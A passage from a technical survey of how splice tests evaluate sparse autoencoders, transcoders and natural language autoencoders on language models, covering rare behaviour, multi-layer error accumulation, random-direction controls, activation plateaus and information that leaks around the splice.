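An SAE can reconstruct an activation exactly if it has two features for each number in the activation, one active when the number is positive and one active when it is negative. This works because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). In Llama-3-8B, where the residual stream has 4,096 numbers, this takes 8,192 features, far fewer than the 131,072 in the SAEs above. But about 4,096 of them are active on every token, and each one just copies a raw number. Only the sparsity requirement rules this solution out. An NLA could do something similar by writing out the numbers as digits, if its explanations were allowed to be long enough.

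A splice score is therefore informative only alongside a limit on the explanation's complexity. For an SAE, that means reporting at least the number of active features and the size of the dictionary. For example, naming 64 active features out of 131,072 takes about 790 bits, and storing their coefficients at 8 bits each takes another 512. The activation itself, at 16 bits per number, takes 65,536 bits. The explanation is about 50 times shorter than the activation, so a small loss increase would be a real achievement. But an explanation that is short in bits can still be unreadable, as a compressed file is.

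The certificate has no term for this kind of complexity, and it becomes easier to obtain as the explanation gets longer. On Llama-3-8B, the stricter version needed about 774,000 passages to beat uniform guessing with 16 active features per token, about 61,000 with 32, and about 1,000 with 128. The identity map would do best, since its gap is zero.

### Rare behaviour

The loss increase is an average over tokens, so a failure counts in proportion to how often it happens. Suppose a model does something unusual on 1 token in 10,000, and the explainer drops the information the model needs for it, raising the loss on each of those tokens by 5 nats. An increase that large cuts the probability of the correct token from, for example, 0.9 to 0.006, which is an almost total failure, but it adds only 0.0005 nats to the average. If the overall loss increase is 0.3 nats, the missing behaviour accounts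 for about 1/600 of it.

Testing on more text doesn't help much. Researchers would need about a billion passages to make the certificate's limit on the gap precise to 0.0005 nats, and even then they couldn't tell from the average which behaviour was missing.

One of the certification experiments shows how little rare features can affect the average loss. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal took the layer 30 SAE for Llama-3-8B and removed from the pool the roughly 17,400 features that had appeared fewer than 50 times in the 2.24 million calibration tokens. The SAE would have used at least one of these features on 89% of the new inputs, but removing them raised the proxy loss only from 6.2064 to 6.2065 bits. The removed features may have done nothing useful, or their replacements may have worked as well. Some of the removed features could also have mattered a great deal on a handful of tokens without noticeably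 changing the average.

Explainers may also neglect rare features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested SAEs on artificial activations built by adding up known features, so that each SAE's dictionary could be checked against the right answer. The activations had 100 dimensions and were built from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost exclusively the most common ones, and the best recovered 43%. The experiment tested only reconstruction, since there was no language model to splice the activations into. But rare features contribute little to average squared error, so training is unlikely to devote much of an SAE's capacity to them, and researchers looking at an average loss are unlikely to notice that they are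 missing.

Damage can also be uneven across tasks. With the layer 30 SAE in place, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on PIQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday physical situations, fell from 80% to 76%. On WinoGrande, where the model chooses which of two words fits a sentence, it fell from 70.5% to 62%. Guessing would score 50%, so the splice removed about two fifths of the model's advantage over chance. With the layer 24 SAE, the loss gap was almost three times as large, but WinoGrande accuracy was slightly higher, at 65%. That difference may be noise, but average loss is clearly not a precise guide to what the spliced model can still do.

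Researchers can address this by measuring the loss increase separately on the text that matters. On 1,000 examples of the unusual behaviour above, a loss of 5 nats per token would be obvious. This works only for behaviour that researchers already know about and can collect examples of, but people often hope an explainer will find behaviour they don't know about.

### Text unlike the test text

A small loss increase on one kind of text may not carry over to another. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on FineWeb (filtered web text), on the Pile, and on text generated by the model under study. They spliced the reconstructions into five models, from GPT-2 Small to an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and measured the loss difference on five datasets. The SAEs trained on FineWeb had clearly larger loss differences and generalised worse across the datasets than those trained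 on the models' own text. The SAEs trained on the Pile did about as well as those trained on the models' own text. The loss increase therefore depends on how well the explainer's training text matches the test text, as well as on the explainer's design.

The certificate has the same limitation because its proof assumes that new passages come from the same source as the test passages. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal replaced 15% of the tokens with random ones, the certificates remained non-vacuous, but they became vacuous on sequences made entirely of random tokens. People may well need explanations for deliberately strange prompts, or for long conversations in a style that the SAE's training text didn't cover, and a loss increase measured on ordinary web text is weak evidence about those.

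### Several layers at once

Most splice tests replace the activation at one layer, but explanations of how a model gets from a prompt to an answer usually involve several layers. A good score at each layer separately doesn't guarantee a good score when researchers replace the activations at all of them together. The first SAE's errors alter the activation that the next SAE receives. That input may be unlike anything in the next SAE's training data, and the next SAE adds errors of its own.

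In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) replaced the residual stream at four, five or seven of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers in the same run. With reconstructions from ordinary SAEs, the loss rose by between 1.59 and 2.37 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about 5 to 11. These increases are far too large for the modified model to stand in for the original.

They also proposed *residualized SAEs* to reduce the damage. Much of the residual stream at one layer is information carried forward from earlier layers, and ordinary SAEs encode it again at each layer. A residualized SAE first predicts the later activation from the earlier one with a fitted linear map (plus a constant), then encodes only the part that the map did not predict. In the spliced model, the map starts from the previous layer's reconstruction, so it can account for some of the change that earlier replacements caused. The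 loss increase on Gemma-2-9B fell to between 0.74 and 1.09 nats, which is less than half the increase with ordinary SAEs but still doubles or triples perplexity.

When several layers are replaced, the loss increase depends heavily on the replacement method. The figures above come from *sequential* replacement, where each SAE encodes the activation that reaches it. In *teacher-forced* replacement, each SAE encodes the clean activation from an unmodified run, so one SAE's errors don't affect the next SAE's input. With this method, the residualized SAEs increased loss on Gemma-2-9B by only 0.03 to 0.06 nats. However, each replacement overwrites the whole residual stream, so the output should depend only on the reconstruction at the last replaced layer. The sequential figure is therefore the relevant one for a claim about layers working together.

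It would be natural to assume that joint damage exceeds the sum of the damage at each layer. Poduval and colleagues tested this with a measure that they call overinteraction:

overinteraction = loss increase with all layers replaced − sum of the loss increases with each layer replaced alone

When four layers of Pythia-1.4B were replaced together using ordinary SAEs, the loss increased by much less than the sum of the four single-layer increases, especially for SAEs with few active features. One likely reason is that information lost at an early layer cannot be lost again later. Errors still accumulate across layers, but adding up the single-layer increases overestimates their combined effect. For residualized SAEs with at least 80 active features, the sum was much closer to the joint result, which makes that result easier to predict. However, under sequential replacement, ordinary SAEs had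 lower loss with the fewest active features, and residualized SAEs did not achieve lower loss than ordinary ones until 160 active features.

### Random baselines

A good score is evidence that an explainer has found what a model uses only if an explainer that cannot have found it should score badly. Researchers have checked this by randomising the model and by randomising parts of the explainer.

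Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights, which contain no learned computations for an SAE to find. In many settings, the SAEs still reconstructed the random models' activations about as accurately as those of the trained models. Another language model's descriptions of the features also predicted where each feature was active about as reliably for the random models as for the trained ones. The similarity was greater for the larger models. However, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers only in the trained models.

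Heap and colleagues explain that the spliced loss makes sense only for a trained model, because a random model predicts very badly whether or not its activations are replaced. On a random model, almost any explainer could produce a loss increase close to zero, since the predictions are already too poor to damage. A small loss increase is therefore informative only where the original activation was contributing to the model's predictions.

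*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* comes closer to the question because it keeps the trained model and restricts the SAE instead. It uses three baselines. In the *frozen decoder* SAE, the feature directions stay at their random starting values. In the *frozen encoder* SAE, the weights that determine when each feature is active stay random. In the *soft-frozen decoder* SAE, the feature directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. All three still learn their other parts from real activations.

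On Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active features per token, a fully trained SAE explained 85% of the variance, compared with 79% for the soft-frozen SAE, 57% for the frozen decoder and 48% for the frozen encoder. The soft-frozen SAEs came close to trained SAEs on spliced loss and KL divergence, and sometimes beat trained ReLU SAEs. The frozen versions did somewhat worse, which the paper calls "modest degradation". The baselines also did well on other common measures. On a test of editing single facts in the model, for example, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.73 and the fully trained one 0.72.

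How damaging this is depends on how random the soft-frozen SAE is. The paper argues that a direction so close to its random start has practically no chance of lining up with a given feature. That is true of close alignment, but a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that value, which leaves plenty of room for learning. The frozen decoder is a cleaner control, and fully trained SAEs clearly beat it on explained variance. Across all the baselines, trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons and on fact editing in 20 of 30, so the claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is somewhat too strong. The experiment does establish that an SAE can get a respectable splice score with directions that are mostly or entirely random, as long as training can choose which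 ones to combine.

Other tests separate trained SAEs from those with a frozen random decoder more sharply. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cites work by Makelov and colleagues on a task where a model is given text such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bag to" and has to continue with "Mary". They tried to control the answer by editing only a few features, and an SAE with a frozen random decoder did markedly worse at this than trained ones. So training produces directions that are better for some purposes, even where the splice score barely reflects it.

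*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends training the frozen baselines alongside any new SAE, with the same data and settings, and reporting the difference on each measure. This seems sensible for the splice test too.

A related problem arises even without random parts. When Cho and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations with the same settings but different random starting values, the two dictionaries shared only about half of their features for GPT-2 Small and about a tenth for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. (They counted two features as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.) *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) reports a more extreme case in SAEs trained with limited compute. Their reconstruction could appear to have stopped improving while the dictionaries from different runs were within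 1.5% of the similarity expected from random ones. Two such SAEs give different lists of features for the same activation, and if they reconstruct it equally well, the splice score gives no reason to prefer either list.

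## Why errors of the same size do different damage

Two SAEs can have the same squared error and still raise a model's loss by very different amounts, because the later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others. Wes Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, reported that SAE errors point in more harmful directions than random errors of the same size. Later experiments indicate that much of this gap came from the kind of random errors he used, although some of it remains at certain layers.

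### The loss around an activation

Splicing moves the activation from h to ĥ. Let δ = ĥ − h be this displacement, which is the error term with its sign reversed. For a small displacement, the loss L is approximately

L(h + δ) ≈ L(h) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss in each direction, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that gives its curvature. The squared error is the squared length of δ, which does not depend on g or H, so it cannot determine how much the loss increases.

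Suppose an activation has only two numbers, with g = (0.2, 0) and a curvature of 4 in the first direction and 0.04 in the second. (These values are invented.) Every displacement in the table has a length of 0.5, so its squared error is 0.25.

| Displacement δ | g·δ | ½ δᵀHδ | Change in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| (−0.5, 0) | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
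| Average over all directions | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first displacement does 120 times as much damage as the third. For random errors, shown in the last row, each direction is as likely as its opposite, so the first-order term averages to zero and the second-order term depends on the average curvature over all directions. For a systematic error, the second-order term depends on the curvature in the direction the error usually takes. If that direction also tends to point up or down the slope, the first-order term doesn't average to zero.

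Systematic errors can also reinforce each other across positions. Suppose errors at 100 positions each push some later activation by one unit. If they all push the same way, the total push is 100 units, but if each has a random sign, the total is typically about 10. The second-order term grows with the square of the total push, so the systematic errors do about 100 times as much damage.

For KL divergence, the first-order term is always zero because the divergence is at its minimum when the two models give the same probabilities. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025) derives the second-order term for a change in the logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. Its matrix is the Fisher information, diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the list of probabilities. With only two possible tokens, the KL divergence is roughly ½p(1 − p)s², where p is now the probability of one token and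 s is the change in the difference between their logits. The same s does more damage when the two probabilities are closer to equal, about 25 times as much at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, carry this measure back to the activation. If J is the matrix describing how each logit responds to each number in the activation, the relevant matrix becomes

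G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

Small displacements in a direction that J maps to zero do not change the prediction. Zaher and colleagues describe an "objective-metric mismatch" in ordinary SAE training, which minimises distance in activation space and ignores G. They did not compute G for the models they studied because it requires a new J at every activation, which takes too much compute at this scale. Most evidence about SAE errors comes from a cruder method, in which researchers push activations in various directions and measure how much the output changes.

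Splicing in a reconstruction with a large squared error can even lower the model's loss. *ScopeSAE* (2026) proposes an SAE whose squared error was almost twice that of a TopK SAE (one that keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients), and whose KL divergence was about 4.5 times as large. Yet the spliced model's loss was lower than the original model's. The paper attributes this to the SAE discarding parts of the activation at right angles to the direction that favours the correct token, which shifts probability towards that token. This fits a negative first-order term.

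Changing how training weights the directions can also raise one error measure while lowering another. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B after *whitening* the activations, which rescales them so that every direction has similar variance. The total squared error in the original space was 2.4 times that of a standard SAE, but the error outside the single dominant direction was 39% lower. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards lowered both errors. In the models where one direction dominates, this method reduced the loss increase by up to 44% with the same number of active features.

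### Gurnee's experiment

Gurnee tested whether squared error is a good stand-in for what researchers care about. He used Bloom's residual-stream SAEs for GPT-2 small and 2 million tokens of text in 128-token passages. At one layer at a time, he replaced each activation with its reconstruction and measured the KL divergence from the original model. He then repeated the run, replacing each activation with a vector exactly as far from the original as the reconstruction was, but in a uniformly random direction from it. If only the size of the error mattered, both replacements would do about the same damage.

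The SAE reconstructions did more damage than the random substitutes. Depending on the layer, their KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high, and their loss increase was about 2 to 4 times as large. The whole distribution of KL values shifted upwards, so a few tokens with very high values could not account for the difference.

*Shrinkage* was an obvious possible cause of the damage, because the sparsity penalty in these SAEs tends to make reconstructions too short. Gurnee tested this by shortening each original activation to the length of its reconstruction without changing its direction, and the KL divergence was almost zero. Stretching each reconstruction back to the original length made the damage slightly worse. The damage therefore came from the direction of the reconstructions.

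The gap might also have arisen because SAE errors at different positions reinforce each other, as in the example of the 100 pushes, while independent random errors don't. To test this, Gurnee replaced the activation at only one position, the 32nd token. All the KL values fell, but the SAE's was still more than twice the random substitute's at that token. The gap therefore exists without reinforcement between positions, though reinforcement may add to the damage.

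The damage to individual tokens varies widely around these averages. For individual tokens at layer 6, Gurnee compared one SAE reconstruction with 500 random substitutes. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical substitute, but many others did much more. Tokens with a large gap in damage at one layer tended to have a large gap at other layers, which suggests that some contexts are consistently hard for SAEs. He found no obvious pattern in which tokens had large gaps, and no correlation with how common the token was.

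The result was also weaker for SAEs trained on attention outputs, where the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7. In a comment on Gurnee's post, the researcher Logan Riggs described the opposite result at GPT-2's first attention layer, where random perturbations with a low cosine similarity to the original activation produced a KL divergence of about 2.6, against 0.46 for an SAE. Riggs thought both results were probably right, and that SAEs might do better than random errors when the errors are large and worse when they are small.

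### The dispute over the random control

The first possible explanation Gurnee listed concerns the random substitute. Suppose that activations have 1,000 dimensions but the model uses only 500 of them. About half of a random displacement's squared length then lies in directions that the model ignores. This isn't true of an SAE error, because it is the difference between a real activation and a reconstruction built from directions learned from real activations.

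The second-order term lets us estimate how large this effect could be. If a model responds equally to r out of n directions and ignores the rest, an error confined to those r directions does n/r times as much damage as a random error of the same length. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so this effect alone could produce Gurnee's ratios of 2.2 to 4.5 if the model responded to between about 170 and 350 directions. Real sensitivity surely varies more gradually across directions, but the calculation shows that a gap of the observed size need not mean that anything is wrong with SAEs.

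In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel found that GPT-2 small was much less sensitive to uniformly random directions than to random directions with the mean and covariance of real activations. It was even more sensitive to directions leading from one real activation towards another.

That second comparison had a flaw, which Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, identified a few months later. A step from the original activation towards another one partly subtracts the original, and the subtraction alone has a large effect. They introduced two controls that leave the original out:

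- The *covariance-matched mixture* is the difference between two artificial activations, both drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations.
- The *real mixture* is the difference between two real activations taken from other text.

If activations are sums of features, as SAEs assume, a real mixture is a combination of features that the model actually uses.

Lee and Heimersheim first reproduced Gurnee's gap with uniformly random directions, then repeated the test with the new controls. The mixtures generally produced KL divergences much closer to those of the SAE reconstructions, and at layer 6 the two were nearly the same for SAEs with a range of sparsities. Results at other layers varied considerably. Lee and Heimersheim concluded that SAE errors are no longer pathologically large by this standard, but did not explain the differences between layers. Later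 papers sometimes report that the effect "disappears" under the better control, which overstates the result.

The opposite objection to uniformly random directions is that they might disrupt the model more than realistic errors would. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), which studies attempts to suppress personal information by editing SAE features, points out that such a direction is nearly at right angles to the region where activations normally lie. The paper adds a control that keeps the size and positions of each edit but uses the directions of 20 other features from the same SAE. Geometry alone doesn't determine whether uniformly random errors are too gentle or too harsh. They were too gentle in GPT-2's residual stream, but researchers would need to check again for each model and site.

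### Activation plateaus

The second-order expansion assumes that errors are small, but it doesn't capture well how models respond to small errors. Heimersheim and Mendel rotated activations at an early layer of GPT-2 small towards random directions while keeping their length fixed. The output barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. When they started from an artificial activation instead of a real one, the output began to change immediately. They call the flat region around a real activation an *activation plateau*.

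They suggest that plateaus come from error correction. On this account, the model represents many more features than it has dimensions, so features interfere with each other slightly, and the model has learned to suppress interference below some threshold. A random perturbation is spread thinly over thousands of features and stays below the threshold for each one, while a perturbation of the same length concentrated in a few features can exceed it. Heimersheim later became less confident in the evidence about sensitive directions because the control was flawed, though the plateaus themselves don't depend on that comparison.

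Later work supports the existence of these plateaus. *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) traces where in the network they emerge. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) uses the same kind of fixed-length rotation and notes that plateaus become more pronounced the farther the measurement is from the perturbation. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* considers the opposite possibility, that later layers amplify a small error from an early one, and separates the two effects by measuring KL divergence at increasing distances downstream of the splice.

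Plateaus make it risky to extrapolate from one error size to another. Under the second-order expansion, doubling an error quadruples the damage, but if the original error was just inside the plateau, doubling it could increase the damage far more than fourfold. *Characterizing stable regions* (2024) finds that plateaus are much larger than the pieces of activation space on which the network's MLPs are exactly linear, so the slope and curvature at the original activation may be of little use in predicting where the plateau ends.

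Lee and Heimersheim took the direction of each SAE error and extended it to lengths of up to 101, in a space where two real activations are on average about 82 apart. For ordinary SAEs, the damage followed roughly the same curve as the covariance-matched control. They also tested SAEs trained to preserve the model's output instead of the activation. These SAEs had large errors, but the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. So a large error can do little damage, but ordinary SAEs evidently don't produce errors of this kind.

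Reconstructions from ordinary SAEs keep some properties of real activations. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) moved activations step by step towards different targets and recorded the step at which the output changed fastest. On average this was step 41.1 for real targets, 41.5 for SAE reconstructions of them, and 52.5 for random targets. The small delay for reconstructions suggests they have lost some information, but the model responds to them almost as it does to real activations.

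### Structure in the error

SAE errors can be partly predicted from the activation, which would be impossible if they were noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a linear map from activations to error vectors on 150,000 activations from Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1 models and tested it on another 97,000. Depending on the SAE, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector. A similar linear fit explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Larger SAEs also tended to have their biggest errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

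Shrinkage alone does not explain why the error is predictable. The reconstructions were about 10% too short, and an error that only points back along the activation is perfectly predictable. But a map that only undid the shrinkage would produce vectors parallel to the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, and the measured similarity was about 0.5.

Engels and colleagues then split the error into the part the map predicts and the remaining *nonlinear error*. At middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, when the number of active features was fixed. It was also harder to decompose. A second SAE trained on it left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part, and the features learned from the nonlinear error were somewhat less interpretable. This suggests that the linear part contains more of the features that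 a larger SAE would eventually learn.

An error can be highly predictable without being especially damaging. The expansion allows for this, because predictability concerns the relationship between δ and h, while the damage depends on δ, g and H. To test whether the more structured part of the error is also the more harmful one, Engels and colleagues added each part back to the reconstruction separately and measured how much of the loss increase this removed. Each part accounted for roughly the share its size would suggest, with perhaps a slightly larger share for the linear part.

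There are several theoretical reasons to expect structured errors. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses an activation with one strong cue plus information spread evenly over many directions. A sparse code recovers the cue easily, but if it can use only K of n directions, it captures at most about K·ln(n)/n of the spread-out part, which is around 13% for 64 active features and 4,096 directions. Gurnee had suggested a concrete case in GPT-2, where information about word position occupies about 20 dimensions, so an SAE needs about 20 active features to represent it accurately.

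*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) examines which features even an optimal dictionary can leave in the error, such as a feature that varies widely while each existing dictionary element is inactive. For SAEs trained on web text, the clearest examples of missing structure involved whitespace and appeared when the researchers tested the SAEs on code. Zaher and colleagues add that error also arises for a geometric reason, because a sum of a few straight directions fits a curved surface imperfectly. In their experiments on 150 artificial surfaces, greater curvature was associated with a larger remaining error at the largest dictionary size.

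The model needs some of this leftover structure. One group of researchers studied how Gemma-2-2B chooses the verb in phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where it has to agree with "girls". They split the model's activations into SAE features and error terms, then replaced most of the residual-stream error terms with their averages. On examples where the model had been confident, this removed most of its preference for the correct verb form. Resetting about 25 SAE features per layer at layers 18 and 19 to their normal values restored most of that preference. The error terms at earlier layers evidently carried information that the model later represented in ordinary features. The researchers couldn't determine whether the errors contained unfinished versions of those features or other features that the SAEs had missed.

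### Adding a random control to a splice score

A random control separates two reasons for a bad splice score, the size of the error and its direction. Suppose SAE A and SAE B both produce a KL divergence of 0.10, while covariance-matched random errors of the same sizes produce 0.10 for A and 0.025 for B. B's errors are smaller, but their directions make them four times as damaging as the random errors. A probably needs more features or more training, whereas B might benefit from a training objective that accounts for the model's output.

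The control also helps researchers account for differences in sensitivity between layers. A KL divergence of 0.10 may reflect a poor reconstruction at one layer and a decent one at a more sensitive layer. This works only if the control resembles realistic errors at the layer being tested, so a covariance-matched or real mixture seems a better default than uniformly random noise. Gurnee's single-token comparison is also worth keeping, because an average ratio near 1 could hide a minority of tokens on which the SAE does much worse than any random draw.

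The ratio shouldn't replace the splice score. An SAE C with a KL divergence of 0.02 and a control value of 0.005 has the same ratio as B and a worse one than A, but it preserves the model's behaviour better than either. A ratio of 1 means only that the SAE's errors are about as harmful as arbitrary errors of the same size. The errors may still remove information that a particular answer depends on, and comparing against a random control doesn't show what that information is.

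## Parts of the original model that stay in place

A splice replaces one activation or one component, and the rest of the original model keeps running. If the explanation has lost information that another part of the model still holds, the later layers may get it from there and predict the next token correctly anyway. The test then overstates how faithful the explanation is. This can happen in several ways, and researchers can check for each.

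### The residual stream around a spliced component

An MLP adds its output to the residual stream. When researchers splice in a transcoder's prediction, the later layers therefore receive

x_next = x_mid + TC(x_mid)

The term x_mid comes straight from the original model. It contains the output of every earlier layer and is often enough to predict the next token fairly well without this MLP. Suppose that setting the MLP's output to zero raises the loss by 0.05 nats and splicing in the transcoder raises it by 0.01. The loss recovered is 1 − 0.01/0.05, or 80%, but there were only 0.05 nats to recover. A transcoder that always returned zero would raise the loss by only 0.05 nats, which would look like an excellent result to anyone who didn't know that removing the MLP has the same effect. Papers should therefore report the loss increase from zeroing the MLP alongside the loss recovered.

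An MLP can contribute useful information even if ablating it barely raises the loss. Suppose that two MLPs both add the information that Dallas is in Texas. Ablating either one raises the loss by only 0.05 nats, because the other still supplies the information, while ablating both raises it by 1 nat. If the transcoders for both MLPs failed to reproduce this information, each would still do well when tested alone, and the problem would appear only when researchers spliced both into the same run. Researchers can control for this by replacing all the MLPs with their transcoders at once and comparing the result with ablating all the MLPs at once. For an SAE, researchers can instead replace the residual stream itself at every position, which leaves no path around the splice.

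*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) gives some evidence of how much this matters. It studies an image model that treats patches of a picture as tokens. Performance stayed close to the original model's when transcoders replaced the MLPs in only the last few layers, but dropped when they replaced the MLPs at all layers and all tokens. Some of that drop must come from accumulated errors, so it isn't a clean measure of how much the untouched layers contributed in the late-layer test. Still, the late-layer result provides little evidence about whether the transcoders could replace the MLPs in the early layers.

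### Original activations at other positions

If researchers splice at only one position, attention in the later layers can still read the original activations at all earlier positions. For example, they might splice only at "is" in the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The reconstruction might contain no information about Texas. But if the original activation at "Dallas" does, a later attention layer can copy that information to "is", and the model can still answer "Austin".

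The control is to splice every position in the passage. This takes little compute for an SAE but a lot for an NLA, which has to write a separate text for each token. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, start from an NLA that reads one position at one layer, and they describe the compute needed to cover every token of a long transcript as a major weakness. To reduce it, they average the activations over windows of up to 256 tokens. This helps with auditing, but it produces only one vector per window, and the control needs one per position.

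But a splice test doesn't need long transcripts. At 100 tokens per explanation, explaining every position in a 128-token passage means generating 12,800 tokens, which should be feasible for a few hundred passages. Researchers without enough compute for that could splice a single position and report how much performance drops when that position alone is ablated.

Some evaluations leave out the start of each passage. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), for instance, discards the first two positions. Treating these separately makes sense because the first token often has an extremely large activation. Delisle and Tan found that one direction accounted for 97% of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B's activations with the first position included and 3% without it. Such tokens often serve as *attention sinks*, which attract a lot of attention regardless of the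 text. If researchers keep the original activation there and splice in reconstructions everywhere else, the later layers still have a working sink that the explainer didn't have to reconstruct. Researchers should report whether they kept the original activations at the skipped positions or only left those positions out of the average.

Even a splice at every position tests the explanations as a set. If the explanation at "Dallas" includes Texas, leaving Texas out of the explanation at "is" will not lower the score. The score seems adequate for a claim about the whole passage, but it is weak evidence about any single explanation.

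NLAs can also bring in information from outside the activation they reconstruct. In one extension, Bazzani and Mossing give the verbalizer the activations from layers 8 to 35 and a summary of earlier positions, while the reconstructor still returns only the activation at layer 24. Splicing this reconstruction in at layer 24 might give the model results that it doesn't normally compute until layer 30. Training limits this problem by pulling the reconstruction towards the real layer 24 activation. To check how much of the problem remains, researchers could replace the extra inputs with their averages and see how much the score falls.

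### Statistics from the original vector

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that NLAs work on rescaled activations because their lengths vary considerably between models and between positions. Denamganaï (2026) points out in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that the training objective therefore depends only on the angle between the original activation and its reconstruction, so the reconstruction's length carries no information.

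To undo the scaling before a splice, researchers have to choose a length. The obvious choice is that of the original activation:

ĥ = ‖h‖ · r / ‖r‖

Here r is the reconstructor's vector and ‖h‖ is the length of the original activation. The length is only one number, but it reaches the later layers without passing through the explanation. It probably matters little on most tokens, since GPT-2's output hardly changed when Gurnee shortened its activations to the length of their SAE reconstructions. It could matter a great deal on an attention sink, where the activation is distinguished largely by its enormous length. Replacing ‖h‖ with the average length over a dataset serves as a control, and the difference between the two scores measures how much the original length contributes.

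Splicing in an SAE's reconstruction can also require statistics from the original activation. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, for example, centre and normalise each token's activation before encoding it, and a splice has to use those statistics to reverse both steps. Delisle and Tan measured how much this affects reconstruction scores. The share of variance left unexplained outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the share left unexplained overall on the original scale, but 1.03 times on the normalised scale. The overall score therefore looks far better on the original scale, where a few very long activations account for most of the variance and the length taken from the original vector helps to reconstruct them.

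Their own method for handling the dominant direction, which they call a *bypass*, computes the component along that direction from the original activation and adds it to the SAE's output. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the direction accounts for 99.9% of the variance, so this component would explain 99.9% of the variance even if the SAE had no active features.

Delisle and Tan acknowledge this and ran a control that counts the borrowed number as part of the explanation. They gave the SAE 63 active features plus the bypass, to match the 64 features of a standard SAE. This kept 99.4% of the improvement in reconstruction outside the dominant direction on Qwen-2.5-7B and 68 to 80% on three other models, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the extra number. For a splice test, the natural baseline is the bypass with every feature set to zero, because only the improvement over that baseline comes from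 the features.

### Later layers that repair errors

Even if researchers replace the whole residual stream at every position, with no borrowed statistics, the later layers keep their original weights and may undo some of the damage. Part of any such repair comes from the same tolerance of small errors that produces the activation plateaus in GPT-2. It seems fair for the score to reflect that tolerance, since the original model has it too.

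A bigger problem arises if later layers recompute lost information. For example, a model might have looked up the state that Dallas is in by layer 10, while the explanation of the layer 10 activation mentions Dallas but not Texas. If an MLP at layer 12 can also look up the state, it will restore the Texas component before the model needs it. The loss increase will then be small, even though the explanation left out an intermediate result that the model would normally have used.

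Models seem to represent the same information repeatedly across layers. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with a separate transcoder for each layer, they found a seven-step path of features, all for Copenhagen, each activating the next. If a splice weakened the signal at one of these steps, later layers might well strengthen it again.

Researchers can look for repair by following the error through the network. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) writes the spliced run as

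â(k) = f_k(â(k−1))

where f_k is layer k of the original model and â is the activation in the spliced run. Comparing â(k) with the original activation at each layer shows whether the gap grows or shrinks. It also helps to check particular features. If the Texas feature is missing just after the splice but active three layers later, the later layers supplied it.

Another control is to splice in reconstructions at the later layers as well. Texas can then reach the output only if it appears in the explanation of at least one of those layers. This test is demanding because, as Poduval and colleagues point out, errors accumulate from one replaced layer to the next.

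Repair is especially important to consider when the explainer's training uses the later layers. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* trains SAEs to minimise the KL divergence at the output, passing each reconstruction through the rest of the model, whose weights are frozen. Leaving out information that the later layers can restore does not increase the KL divergence, so training favours using the SAE's limited number of active features for something else.

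### Replacement models in circuit tracing

The replacement models of Ameisen and colleagues (2025) show how much depends on which parts stay in place. They trained cross-layer transcoders to stand in for all the MLPs of a language model. Each feature reads the residual stream x at one layer j and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one:

a(j) = JumpReLU(W(j) x(j))

ŷ(k) = D(1→k) a(1) + D(2→k) a(2) + … + D(k→k) a(k)

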